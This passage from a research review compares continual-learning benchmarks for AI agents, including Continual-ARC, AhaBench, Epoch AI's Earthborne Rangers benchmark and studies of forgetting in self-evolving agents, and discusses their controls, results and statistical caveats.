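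### Measuring what the agent learned

Budget used depends on existing skill as well as learning, so Lenton and colleagues also ran a reset control for each method. The share learned over the stream is

L = (U₀ − U) / (U₀ − U*),

where U is the average budget used with memory, U₀ is the average for the reset control, and U* is what an agent with perfect memory would use. Perfect memory costs as much as the reset control on the first encounter with each task and nothing afterwards.

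Suppose the reset control uses 40% of the budget on every instance. One instance in eight is a first encounter, so an agent with perfect memory would use 5% on average, which leaves at most 35 points to save. An agent that uses 26% has saved 14 of those points, so its share learned is 0.4. This measure resembles normalized gain, except that its denominator excludes the budget any agent must use on first encounters.

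Comparing early and late encounters with a task would not work here, because the later grids happened to be harder. With every model, a memoryless agent used 3 to 16 points more of its budget on returning tasks than on first encounters.

After the stream, Lenton and colleagues froze the agent and gave it two tests of 100 instances each. The first has four new grids for each of the 25 tasks in the stream, and measures what they call memorization, although the agent has to remember a rule or a way of finding it, not an output. The second has 100 tasks from the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set that never appeared in the stream, and measures generalization. Every instance starts from the agent's state at the end of the stream, so the agent cannot learn during the tests. The score on each test is the share of the reset control's spending that the agent saved:

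S = (U₀ − U) / U₀.

The 100 unseen tasks are public, so a model may have trained on them. The reset control has the same advantage, so a saving still comes from the stream. S measures the share of the budget saved, so it is 0.5 when the budget used falls from 2% to 1%, but only 0.1 when it falls from 100% to 90%. The shares are therefore only meaningful alongside the budgets.

### Two simple kinds of memory

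An agent can save budget on returning tasks just by keeping the demonstrations it has already bought, without remembering any rules. Lenton and colleagues measured this with a replay-only cache, which stores each task's demonstrations and shows them again for free when the task returns. The model still has to infer the rule each time. On the seen tasks, the cache saved 0.37 of the reset control's spending with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and 0.44 with GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger one. These savings are a baseline that a memory system should at least match.

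A program library goes further by having the model write a Python program for the rule and storing the program if it reproduces every demonstration. When the task returns, the library runs the program first, and the model repairs it only if the answer is wrong. The library saved 0.65 on the seen tasks with Qwen and 0.81 with GLM.

Neither memory produced a measurable saving on the unseen tasks, as expected, because a demonstration or program for one rule does not solve a task with a different rule.

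The program library needs its own reset control, a run with its memory wiped, because checking a program before submitting its output prevents wrong answers even when nothing carries over between instances. In that control, GLM's program library used 19.2% of the budget on the seen tasks, compared with 39.0% for a simple loop without program checking. If the simple loop had been the baseline, the program library's saving would have been about 0.91 instead of the 0.81 measured against its own control.

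### Three harnesses as shipped

Lenton and colleagues then tested three harnesses that each store experience in their own way: prime-agent, hermes-agent and openclaw. Each instance began a new conversation, so only what the harness had stored could carry over. The researchers told the agents that tasks would return with fresh inputs and that each demonstration or wrong answer would add 1 to the charge. The table shows the share saved on the seen tasks with GPT-6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model, at high reasoning effort.

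| Harness | As shipped | Asked to save useful information | Expert guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| prime-agent | −0.05 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| hermes-agent | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| openclaw | −0.04 | 0.07 | 0.64 |

With the same model, the replay-only cache saved 0.51 and the program library 0.73. None of the harnesses as shipped saved a measurable amount, each for a different reason. In prime-agent, a note survives the session only if the model marks it as global, and GPT-6 Luna never did so in 600 sessions. In hermes-agent, stored skills reached the model on almost every return, but they mostly contained general advice about solving puzzles. In openclaw, a memory becomes permanent only after the agent has searched for it several times, which never happened.

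The second column shows that saving more is not enough. When Lenton and colleagues asked the agents to save anything that might help later, openclaw's agent wrote 84 notes, 50 of them named after particular tasks. But in the 131 returns for which logs survive, it read a note named after the current task only once.

GLM-5.3 Flash had a retrieval problem in prime-agent too. It saved 106 notes, including a rule in words for each of the 25 tasks. However, prime-agent displayed at most six notes at the start of an instance, and selected them before the task appeared. On 154 returns, GLM had already saved a note about the task, but prime-agent displayed such a note on only 40 of them. GLM solved every instance on those 40 returns and used 10.6% of the budget. It used 23.7% on the other 114, about the same as the reset control's 24.7%. The 40 returns were not a random sample, so some of the difference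 could come from easier tasks.

Expert guidance told the agent to write a program for each task, check it against the demonstrations, save it in a known folder and look there when the task returned. Without guidance, GLM's share saved on the seen tasks averaged 0.25 over three runs, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.37. Guidance raised it to 0.74 in one run, and two further runs gave 0.75 and 0.62. Most of the improvement came from the files the agent kept. With guidance but wiped memory, it used 17.7% of the budget, compared with 4.6% when it kept its files.

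The harnesses could therefore store and retrieve useful knowledge, but the guidance gave the model the same procedure as the program library. The experimenters had already worked out what was worth keeping, so the result does not show that an agent would do so on an unfamiliar job.

Two configuration problems also affect the harness results. Some of prime-agent's built-in Python skills failed to load, but reruns with them installed found no difference beyond chance. Lenton and colleagues left openclaw's memory search unconfigured in the as-shipped condition and turned it on in the other two, so openclaw's conditions differ in more than the instructions. A short rerun of the as-shipped condition with search turned on still produced no permanent memories.

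### Notes against weight updates

Continual-ARC scores agents only on the feedback they use, so it allows a comparison between storing text and changing the model's weights. Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with DAgger, an imitation-learning method. Qwen worked through the stream in prime-agent, and the teacher model, GLM, gave its own reply to each situation Qwen reached. Training on those replies updated an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model.

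They also had GLM work through the stream and write notes and programs for Qwen to use, so that both kinds of memory had the same teacher.

| What Qwen3.5-9B had available | Saved on seen tasks | Saved on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes, as shipped | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Its own notes, with expert guidance | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| GLM's notes and programs, with guidance for both models | 0.34 | −0.05 |
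| All of GLM's saved files, in every prompt | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| An adapter trained on GLM's replies | 0.57 | 0.29 |

On the seen tasks, text worked about as well as training once the prompt included all of it. GLM's 71 files took up about 89,000 tokens of every prompt and saved 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the adapter, a difference within the margin of error. Only the adapter helped on the unseen tasks.

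Part of the 0.29 came from Qwen learning to use the harness, prime-agent. Before training, Qwen often failed to write actions that prime-agent could read, and it solved only 18 of the 100 unseen tasks there, compared with 31 in a simple loop without tools. After training, it solved between 47 and 52 and used 60.4% of the budget. The untrained model used 73.2% in the simple loop, so the saving relative to that was roughly 0.17. This is a better estimate of how much Qwen improved at the puzzles themselves, although the two setups also differed in other ways.

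The adapter also received far more information than any notes could hold. GLM's replies came to 21.3 million tokens, 162 times Qwen's context window, and training took 263 GPU-hours and cost an estimated $1,182. Lenton and colleagues tried two other training methods, one using only Qwen's own successes and one using GLM's moves as hints, but neither worked reliably. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can acquire a general skill from a stronger model's behaviour over a short stream, but not that an agent can do so from its own experience.

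*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent without a stronger teacher. When the agent fails a task, it reflects on the attempt, writes up to 24 short training examples for itself and trains a small adapter on them. It then retries the task and saves the adapter for similar tasks. On 165 research and assistant tasks from GAIA, this raised the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B from 38.8% to 55.8%, 10.3 points higher than putting the same kind of reflections in the context. Much of the 17-point increase could come from retrying, since allowing three attempts alone added 10.9 points. Adapters trained only on easier GAIA tasks also raised success on harder, unseen ones by 10.5 points, which is better evidence of learning.

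An adapter trained for the wrong task made the agent worse than the original model, so an agent that stores lessons in weights still needs to retrieve the right one. Written lessons can also do harm when retrieved for the wrong task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) reports that one rule improved results when it was retrieved only for its own kind of task, but caused losses when it was retrieved for every task.

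An agent can also combine the two kinds of memory. *Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning* (2026) describes an agent that writes strategy notes for immediate use and, less often, updates its weights using selected records of past work.

### Whether notes can help with unseen tasks

In principle, notes could have helped with the unseen puzzles, because puzzles with different rules often use the same operations, such as moving objects or filling cells. Hodel's software builds all 400 training rules from a library of 160 functions. An agent that saved such functions separately could recombine them for a new rule.

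Lenton and colleagues told GLM to build a library of functions as it worked through the stream. By the end it had saved 75, but only one was used by more than one program, and 21 contained the whole solution to a task. The library brought no savings on the unseen tasks. They then gave GLM the actual functions behind the stream's rules, and there were still no savings. GLM used these functions in fewer than a tenth of the test instances, and even a perfect library could not replace the demonstrations needed to identify a new rule. GLM didn't benefit from a library of functions in these tests, but a model that used one more often might.

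Earlier work did find some benefit from more abstract notes. *ARCMEMO* (Ho, Si and colleagues, 2025) stored separate concepts from solved ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, each with a description of when it applied, and gave the model only those that seemed relevant to the current puzzle. The score rose from 55.17 to 59.33. That score measured solved puzzles, while Lenton and colleagues scored feedback, so the two results don't conflict directly. They suggest that a note's content and how the agent selects it affect whether it transfers.

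Repeated rewriting can also spoil a useful note. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to 33 generated puzzles that it could already solve at least sometimes, and had it summarise them into lessons. Its average accuracy on the same puzzles was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of updates. In other environments, showing the agent raw records of past work was competitive with summarised lessons. Like the replay-only cache, the raw records show whether summarising adds anything to the original experience.

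### How far the Continual-ARC results extend

Most of the Continual-ARC runs used relatively small models on ARC-AGI-1, the easiest of the benchmark's three puzzle sets. Lenton and colleagues also tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and found a similar pattern. On seen tasks, the program library saved 0.92, prime-agent with guidance 0.66 and the replay-only cache 0.37, while prime-agent as shipped saved nothing measurable. None saved a measurable amount on unseen tasks. Lenton and colleagues did not test weight training on ARC-AGI-2, so the evidence for its advantage on unseen tasks comes from one small model on the easiest puzzle set. Early results on ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games, also showed no measurable benefit from prime-agent's memory.

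The comparison of memory methods does not depend on one order of tasks. With GLM, in each of nine runs across seven different streams, the program library and the guided harness saved more on seen tasks than the cache, and the cache saved more than the harness as shipped.

A stronger model may get more from its notes in another setting. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 42 simulated robot tasks, with three test layouts each. Adding a working memory to an otherwise fixed memory system raised the success rate from 40.83% to 66.11%. But the tasks were already familiar, so the new layouts are comparable to the new grids in Continual-ARC's seen test, not to its unseen tasks.

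Lenton's employer builds agent systems, and the unfavourable results are for three harnesses built by other developers. The authors disclosed this and released their code and records of every run, so those developers can check how their harnesses were configured.

### Reusable insights in AhaBench

Continual-ARC varies what the agent keeps from a fixed stream. In *AHABENCH*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead change the experience that comes before a fixed test. They define an insight as a reusable rule or relationship, such as a way of asking questions or a method of calculation, and judge it by its effect on later work. The benchmark has three parts. All the agents they tested had fixed weights.

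In the first part, an agent reads the opening of a mystery and asks a partner up to 20 questions to work out the hidden explanation. It does this for seven stories, starting with a complete example dialogue as a hint and getting smaller hints until the seventh story has none. After each story, the agent sees the solution, the example dialogue and its own score. The control attempts only the seventh story. The stories appear in four languages with three repetitions, giving up to 84 comparisons per model. GPT-5.4 plays the partner and grades the explanations out of 100, and its grades closely matched those of human annotators in a sample of 100.

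| Model | Without earlier stories | After six stories | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 41.62 | 44.42 | 2.80 | −2.55 to 9.76 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 24.49 | 37.06 | 12.57 | 7.42 to 20.00 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 32.21 | 36.29 | 4.08 | −0.84 to 9.75 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 22.38 | 18.54 | −3.84 | −22.45 to 4.34 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking | 9.40 | 15.33 | 5.93 | −1.33 to 14.26 |

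Only Qwen 3.6 Plus clearly benefited. It scored an average of 50.06 points above its control on the first six stories, where it had hints, but only 12.57 points above it without them, so most of the early improvement came from the hints. Even the 12.57-point gain may not come entirely from better questioning, because the earlier stories also show the agent how the grader marks an explanation, which the control doesn't see. A control that had seen unrelated dialogues with the same grading would help separate the two effects. With only seven stories, the benchmark could miss gains smaller than about 10 to 15 points for most of the models.

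The second part tests whether an agent can transfer a calculation to a new input. The agent first attempts one instance of a mathematical programming problem. It then receives either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation and working code, and attempts the same calculation on a new input. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of 50 tasks after receiving the explanation and code, but 6% after the answer alone. GPT-5.4 solved 78% and 34%, and DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking solved 90% and 0%.

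After full teaching, an agent may succeed by doing little more than running the supplied code on a new input. This is useful adaptation, but the agent has not discovered the method. Cheng and colleagues did not test the explanation and the code separately, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

They argue that agents also learn something from the answer alone, because GPT-5.4 improved from 56.5% without teaching to 73.9% with the answer. Those percentages cover only the 23 tasks on which it gave an answer in all three conditions. Their figures imply that GPT-5.4 solved 17 of the full 50 tasks in each of these two conditions. With the answer, it was more accurate when it responded, but it ran out of time or otherwise failed to respond more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview improved on the full set, from 10 correct answers to 16.

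In the third part, the agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. It sees the current state of the business and up to eight summaries of recent events. Cheng and colleagues measure profit throughout the year as well as at the end, so that slow recoveries show up. In a version without unexpected incidents, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro finished with an average profit of $495, but its average balance over the year was a loss of $10. GPT-5.4's earnings rose from $5.69 a day in the first three months to $7.67 in the last three, while Kimi K2.6's fell from $5.89 to $2.86.

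Daily profit might rise because the agent learned which products sell, or because it had built up cash and stock. This part has no reset control to tell these explanations apart. Cheng and colleagues propose one for future work, in which two agents would start from the same saved state of the business and face the same future demand, but only one would receive a rule learned from earlier experience.

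## Repeated play of one unfamiliar game

*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether an agent improves when it plays the same long board game ten times. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, launched the benchmark in July 2026. In Earthborne Rangers, the player explores a wilderness, overcomes obstacles and completes missions, almost entirely by playing cards. A full campaign lasts 20 to 25 in-game days, but each benchmark playthrough covers only the first five, which take an experienced person two to four hours.

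The agent can complete up to 21 objectives, including missions, rewards and notable story events, and it has to find out what they are. It can use the first eight playthroughs however it likes, because only the last two count. Its topline score is the better of those two.

The agent starts with a short version of the rules and can open the full rulebook, look up cards, view the map and keep a folder of notes. The harness compacts the agent's history several times per playthrough, so the agent has to write down specific details to keep them. Information from the first playthrough can reach the tenth only through these notes or the compaction summaries.

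### Why the game is obscure and text-based

A model might already have learned good strategy for a popular game during training. *Continual Learning Bench* avoids this problem by inventing facts, whereas Epoch chose a game with little useful strategic advice online. The agent can read all the rules, so it mostly has to learn which strategies work, such as which deck to build or when to deal with a threat before pursuing an objective.

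Text matters because many models are weaker with images than with words. If a game depended on reading a board, a flat score could reflect poor vision instead of poor learning. Earthborne Rangers needs little spatial reasoning, and a text-based tool finds routes for models that struggle with the map. Epoch also wanted a long game that combined strategy with turn-by-turn tactics, since models were already fairly good at short puzzle games.

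The benchmark does not test agents on a second game, so the score cannot show whether an agent has become better at learning games in general.

### The July 2026 result

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs. All three stayed far below the 20 objectives an experienced human player achieved. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 from the start, which suggests greater initial skill. Epoch found no sign that models' ability to learn during the test had improved over the previous year.

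Much of the trouble came from fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the top of the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The deck is therefore the player's health, remaining time and supply of cards all at once. If a 24-card deck loses one card per round to normal drawing and f cards to fatigue, a day lasts

24/(1 + f) rounds.

This formula reproduces the figures that Epoch gives.

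| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

Over five days, the expert gets about 75 rounds and the agents about 39. The agents often pursued objectives recklessly while creatures and obstacles were still wearing them down, and they left useful cards unplayed. They did not correct this with practice, which Epoch considers the main limit on their scores.

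Fatigue can also fall for reasons unrelated to skill. Gemini's fatigue was very low in playthroughs 21 to 24 only because it was ending each game as fast as possible to reach the six that counted. A researcher who looked only at fatigue could have mistaken this wasted practice for learning.

The agents also tried few decks. Before each playthrough, the player chooses one of four backgrounds, one of four specialties and one of two roles, which gives 32 basic types of deck. Epoch estimates that the strongest deck's maximum score might be twice that of the weakest, so a player with many practice games has good reason to compare them. Yet every model used a single type in at least half of its practice games, and at least one model never switched.

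Too little exploration is only part of the explanation, though. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8, but they did not learn from practice either. Trying another deck helps only if the agent can tell whether a bad result came from the deck or from how it played.

Epoch based the July scores on only one to three independent runs per model. That was enough to show that the agents were not approaching expert play, but Epoch could have missed a modest improvement.

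### Would better notes have helped?

An agent might fail to improve because it writes poor notes or because it cannot apply good ones. To find out which, Epoch gave the agents a strategy guide containing all the advice that one experienced player could think of. The guide added between 2 and 3.5 objectives, depending on the model, so better notes would have helped, but the agents still remained well below 20. A player who knows that fatigue is dangerous must still decide which of several threats to deal with on a given turn.

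Epoch later replaced the guide with a more detailed one that recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to a high score. The new guide had a larger effect, but it is a less direct test of note-taking. It is close to an answer sheet, so a high score with it shows that the agent can carry out a known plan. An agent writing its own notes would first have to discover the plan.

The expert guidance in *Continual-ARC* told agents how to save and reuse their own solutions, whereas Epoch's guide supplied the solution. Comparing the two kinds of help in the same game would show whether an agent mainly lacks a good procedure for taking notes or good ideas to put in them.

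### A control with less practice

On July 27, Epoch increased the number of independent runs to at least ten per model and introduced a control. In the control, the agent plays only two games, both of which count, and its instructions are to score as high as possible immediately. Let B(n) be the average topline score in runs of n playthroughs. The learning score is then

L = B(10) − B(2).

For example, an agent that averages 9 objectives after eight practice games and 7 without them has a learning score of 2. The agent gets two scored attempts in each condition, so best-of-two scoring does not give the practised agent an extra chance.

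Epoch's control differs slightly from the reset control that other benchmarks use, because the agent keeps its notes between the two games. Suppose an agent scores 6 in its first game, 8 in its second and 10 after eight games of practice. Wiping its memory before each game would leave it at 6, for a gain of 4. Epoch's control would give it a topline score of 8, for a learning score of 2. The learning score therefore measures the value of the extra practice rather than of everything the agent remembers.

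At first, the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero, which Epoch attributes to poor note-taking. But by October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives from practice in one setting, and other frontier models had gained between 2 and 3. The July finding of no improvement therefore no longer holds for frontier models, although most of them still gain only a small part of the 21 objectives from repeated play.

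The gain of 5 is harder to interpret than the change in the overall picture. Epoch AI gives no confidence interval for it and does not specify the setting. The best result from several models and settings also tends to be inflated by chance. In September, Epoch cut its larger experiments from ten runs to five to pay for more kinds of experiment. If topline scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 objectives, a comparison of five runs with five others would have a 95% interval of roughly ±3. That would be precise enough to detect a gain of 5 but not a gain of 2.

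Epoch also changed the instructions and the compaction settings between July and October. The newer models are probably better at learning, since the older ones showed no gain even with the new control and larger samples. Rerunning GPT-5.5 under the current settings would show how much of the difference comes from changes to the test.

Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have averaged above the median human score and occasionally matched the best human players, but some of that rise may reflect initial skill rather than learning from practice. In September, Epoch stopped publishing charts of its learning experiments, so the public leaderboard now ranks models by final score and does not show how much each gained from practice.

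### Scores that depend on compaction

Changing the compaction threshold moved some scores as much as eight games of practice did. The July 27 revision raised the threshold at which the harness compacts the history from 250,000 tokens to about 90% of each model's context window. Epoch then ran five models at both thresholds.

| Model | Change in score at the lower threshold (percentage points) | Change in objectives |
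|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 | −2.5 |

GPT-5.5 did much better when the harness compacted its history sooner, while Fable 5 did much worse. Switching both models from one compaction threshold to the other would change the difference between them by about 25 percentage points, or more than 5 objectives. Any single threshold therefore favors some models over others, and a longer context does not always help.

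The threshold could also affect the learning score. An agent that plays ten games has to preserve its early lessons through many more compactions than an agent that plays two. If the summaries omit those lessons, practice will appear less useful than it might with a different threshold.

In August, Epoch responded by running every model at both settings and reporting the better result. This reduced the risk of penalising a model for an unsuitable threshold, but it also let luck raise scores. If two settings are equally good and their measured averages have independent, normally distributed errors, taking the higher average inflates the score by about 0.56 standard errors. In September, Epoch returned to 250,000 tokens for every model except the Claude Fable series, the only models that clearly benefited from more. Older leaderboard results still use the better of the two settings.

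### The better of two games

Until late July, a run's score was the average of its final games. Epoch then switched to the better of the last two, to match its study of human players. This raises scores even if the agent plays no better, by about 0.56 standard deviations when game scores are independent and normally distributed. Models that Epoch has not retested still have scores under the old rule, so a chart of progress can exaggerate the improvement.

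Scoring by the better of two games can also count greater variance as learning. Suppose an agent always completes 8 objectives without practice, but after practice tries a risky strategy that yields 4 or 12 with equal probability. Its average is still 8, but the better of two games averages 10, because 75% of pairs include at least one 12. The learning score would therefore be 2. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether a real user could also try twice and keep the better result. Reporting the average of the two games alongside the better one would reveal such cases.

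### The card that Epoch banned

GPT-6 Astra broke the pattern of modest scores by exploiting one powerful card. It scored perfectly in more than half of its attempts, according to an October update summarised on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, a profile of one of the benchmark's creators. The card let it bypass much of the game's difficulty, including fatigue and the need to travel efficiently. Earlier models had played the same card, but not to its full potential. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called the strategy a creative way to break the benchmark.

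The card Astra used was a legitimate part of the game, and the best human player in Epoch's study used it too. Epoch nevertheless banned the card on September 22 and removed it from the reference materials, because it wanted the benchmark to measure learning across the whole game, not whether a model can find "one weird trick".

The ban does improve the test in one respect, because scores that had reached the maximum have room to rise again. Without the card, the agent again has to manage fatigue, plan routes and choose among several useful decks, so its score depends on many lessons instead of one.

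But the ban also narrows the kind of learning the test rewards. Finding a strategy that bypasses the usual difficulties is a valuable form of adaptation, and in most jobs an employer would welcome it. If designers remove each shortcut after the best agent finds it, their benchmark will favour agents that improve in the ways the designers expected. This concern is stronger because Epoch decided on the ban after seeing the results.

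If Astra saw the strategy as soon as it read the card, its high score reflected initial skill. But if Astra needed several practice games to find the strategy, banning the card removed a clear case of learning from experience. Running the two-game control with the card allowed would show which happened.

As a compromise, Epoch bans the card for the leaderboard but keeps testing new models with it allowed as a side experiment. This is better than discarding the original game, provided Epoch reports both results. Epoch also tested several other strong models and found that the ban did not significantly affect their topline scores, so it left most older scores unchanged. It replaced the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 with results from the new version.

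### Letting agents divide the practice

In September, Epoch also introduced a multi-agent version, because agents kept repeating the same strategies. A head agent can play the games itself or delegate them to as many as four subagents, which can play at the same time. It can also message them while they play. The scored games stay locked until all the practice is over.

Delegation could make exploration easier, since the head agent can assign a different deck to each subagent. But playing games in parallel limits what the agent can learn from one game before starting another. An agent that plays eight practice games one after another can revise its strategy after every game. If it plays them in two batches of four, it can use the results of the first batch in the second, but it cannot use the final result of one game in another game of the same batch.

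A higher score with subagents would not necessarily mean better learning, because each subagent also has its own context and can concentrate on one game. To isolate the value of practice, a researcher would have to give the two-game control the same subagents. Epoch publishes results from the subagent version in separate articles, and the leaderboard still uses single agents.

### The external audit

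Epoch hired Generality Labs, an independent organisation that audits benchmarks, to review the original version of EBR-bench. In its audit, dated July 31, Generality Labs praised the benchmark as a game but was more critical of it as a test of continual learning. It concluded that the benchmark might measure such learning but was weaker because it did not bring out what the models could do. It also found a bug in the game software, which Epoch fixed on August 27. Generality Labs gave no overall verdict because it did not yet have a standard review format.

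| The auditors' suggestion | Epoch's response |
|---|---|
| Run the agent without notes or compaction | Partly adopted, through the two-game control |
| Make the agent reorganise its notes regularly | Declined |
| Allow substantially more playthroughs | Declined after trying 18 |
| Warn the agent before compaction and align it with breaks in the game | Declined |
| Use the same compaction method for every model | Declined |

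The two-game control reduces note-taking and compaction but eliminates neither. Epoch judged it impractical to remove both, because a single playthrough overflows the context several times. The overflow is a good reason to keep compaction, but it does not rule out removing only the notes folder. A ten-game run without notes would show how much of the gain is possible with compaction summaries alone.

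The auditors recommended reorganising notes because agents left contradictions in place and filled their files with irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch replied that maintaining notes is part of the ability it wants to measure, and gave a similar reason for not warning agents about compaction. This fits its aim of testing models with little outside help, but it means a low score shows only that an agent did not learn under these conditions. The same agent might learn well if its harness prompted it to review its notes after each game. Epoch accepts that the benchmark probably does not measure the upper limit of what models can learn.

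Epoch found the argument for using the same compaction method for every model compelling, but kept each provider's own method because people are likely to use it in practice. Its scores therefore reflect both the model and its compaction software.

Epoch may need to revisit its decision about longer runs. It tried runs of 18 playthroughs between late July and September and found that the extra practice had little effect for its cost. An agent that learns nothing from eight practice games is unlikely to learn much from sixteen, but one that gains 5 objectives from eight might keep improving. Results from weaker learners don't show whether it would.

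### Comparing agents with people

At launch, Epoch's human reference was a single experienced player, who had completed 20 of the 21 objectives. To get a better comparison, Epoch recruited 15 people with varying experience of the game and ran a study from July 15 to August 15, 2026. Two dropped out early, so the published results cover 13 people. The highest human score so far is 21 out of 21.

The participants used the same game software as the agents, through a text interface that Epoch had made slightly easier for people to read. They received nearly the same information, and Epoch strongly encouraged them not to look for help online. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a bonus of 25% for completing at least 10 objectives and 50% for completing at least 15. Like the agents, they had ten playthroughs, and the last two were scored. Because the games took so long, they could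 stop early, but they had to declare in advance that their next two playthroughs would be scored, so they couldn't pick their best results afterwards.

The sample came from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, so its average is not an estimate for the general population. Players also received pay and bonuses, so the comparison is with motivated players, not casual ones.

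Epoch calculated each human participant's learning score by subtracting the better of their first two game scores from the better of their final two. It could not use the same method as for the agents, because researchers can start a fresh copy of an agent and give it only two games, but a person cannot forget eight games and start again.

This method may exaggerate human learning. The participants knew that their first games would not count, so they could explore instead of trying to score, while the agents in the two-game control had to do their best immediately. Epoch argues that the bias is probably small, because the game is hard for beginners anyway and, according to its records, participants made an earnest effort from the start. Using the same method on agents would be riskier, since Gemini's rushed practice games show that an agent's unscored play can be far below its ability.

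Because of the card ban, the human players and current models also played under different rules. The card was still allowed when the human study ended in August, and the top player used it. Current models play without it. The highest human score therefore shows what was possible in the original game, but it is not a fair target for agents playing the new version.

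## Retesting old tasks to detect forgetting

An agent can improve at new tasks while getting worse at ones it has already learned. To detect this forgetting, researchers test an agent just after it learns a task, have it work on other tasks, and then retest it on the first. EBR-bench would not reveal this forgetting because its agents play only one game.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined the measure that later benchmarks adapted. Let R(i, j) be the score on task j after the agent has learned tasks 1 to i. With T tasks, backward transfer is the average of

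R(T, j) − R(j, j)

over every task except the last, which has nothing after it. Suppose an agent learns three tasks. Its score on the first is 0.80 at the time and 0.60 at the end, and its score on the second rises from 0.70 to 0.75. Backward transfer is (−0.20 + 0.05)/2, or −0.075. The average hides most of the loss on the first task, so it is worth reporting the change on each task as well.

A system can have zero backward transfer and still learn poorly. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks to recognise rotated handwritten digits. Using a separate small network for each task gave zero backward transfer but a final accuracy of only 0.56. Their own method, which checked each update against stored examples of old tasks, reached 0.86 with a backward transfer of +0.05.

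### How an agent can forget with fixed weights

Even if its weights stay fixed, an agent can lose a skill that depends on its notes, its context or its tools.

An agent may fail an old task because it overwrote the note that held the skill, or because the memory system retrieves a different note that looks just as relevant. A crowded context can also push out information the agent needs. In *GTAGym* (2026), which tests agents in a commercial video game, Kimi K3 correctly identified a rooftop objective but pursued a driving objective instead after the harness compressed its history. A later summary dropped the original goal. Long histories also helped in the same game, as when GPT-6 Astra remembered that one approach was blocked and tried another.

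Finally, the harness may grow. An agent that reliably chose the right tool from 20 may choose wrongly from 200, even if its notes are unchanged.

### Overwritten prompts and the wrong memories

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) compared three ways of learning with the same model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. ReasoningBank stores a lesson after each task and retrieves the most similar one for the next. GEPA rewrites a strategy section in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every task. Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, the memory files and the harness code, and keeps an edit only if it improves accuracy on the current kind of task.

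The agents worked through four streams of tasks in blocks of 50, with one kind of task per block. One stream covered three databases, another covered two kinds of request that used the same tools, a third covered three unrelated environments, and the longest combined databases and tool use. Nobody told the agents when the kind of task changed. After each block, the researchers froze the agent and tested it on held-out tasks of every kind in the stream, with eight attempts at each task.

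The table shows averages over the four streams, in percentage points relative to the starting agent.

| Method | Gain on each kind of task just after its block | Loss from learning other kinds | Advantage at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Chen and colleagues call the first column plasticity and the negative of the second stability, but they calculate both differently than *Continual Learning Bench* does. The loss includes both forgetting after a block and any drop below the starting accuracy that occurs before the agent has seen that kind of task. GEPA had the largest loss but still finished with the largest advantage, so the agent that forgets least is not necessarily the most useful.

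The worst forgetting came from two kinds of request that looked almost identical. The agent had to ask for missing details in the first kind, but was penalised for asking needless questions in the second, where the user had supplied everything. Before training, the agent asked for missing details in less than 6% of attempts. With GEPA, this rose to 29.8% and accuracy increased by 15.5 points. After 50 requests of the second kind, GEPA had rewritten the prompt to favour immediate action. The agent then asked for missing details in only 11.2% of attempts and lost 13.0 of the 15.5 points it had gained.

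ReasoningBank lost 8.0 of the 12.5 points it had gained on the same requests, even though it didn't overwrite its lessons. By the end, 52% of the test requests with missing details retrieved a lesson from the other kind of request. The two kinds were worded so similarly that no similarity threshold could have separated them. In the stream of unrelated environments, where the wording differed clearly, ReasoningBank retrieved the right kind of lesson and showed no forgetting.

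Rules for different databases also competed for space in GEPA's prompt. As the agent moved through three databases, the share of the strategy section covering the first fell from 100% to 40%, and accuracy on that database fell from 7.5 points above the starting level to 2.0 below. Mixing the tasks did not solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues interleaved the four kinds of task in the longest stream, GEPA's final advantage fell from 5.8 points to 0.9.

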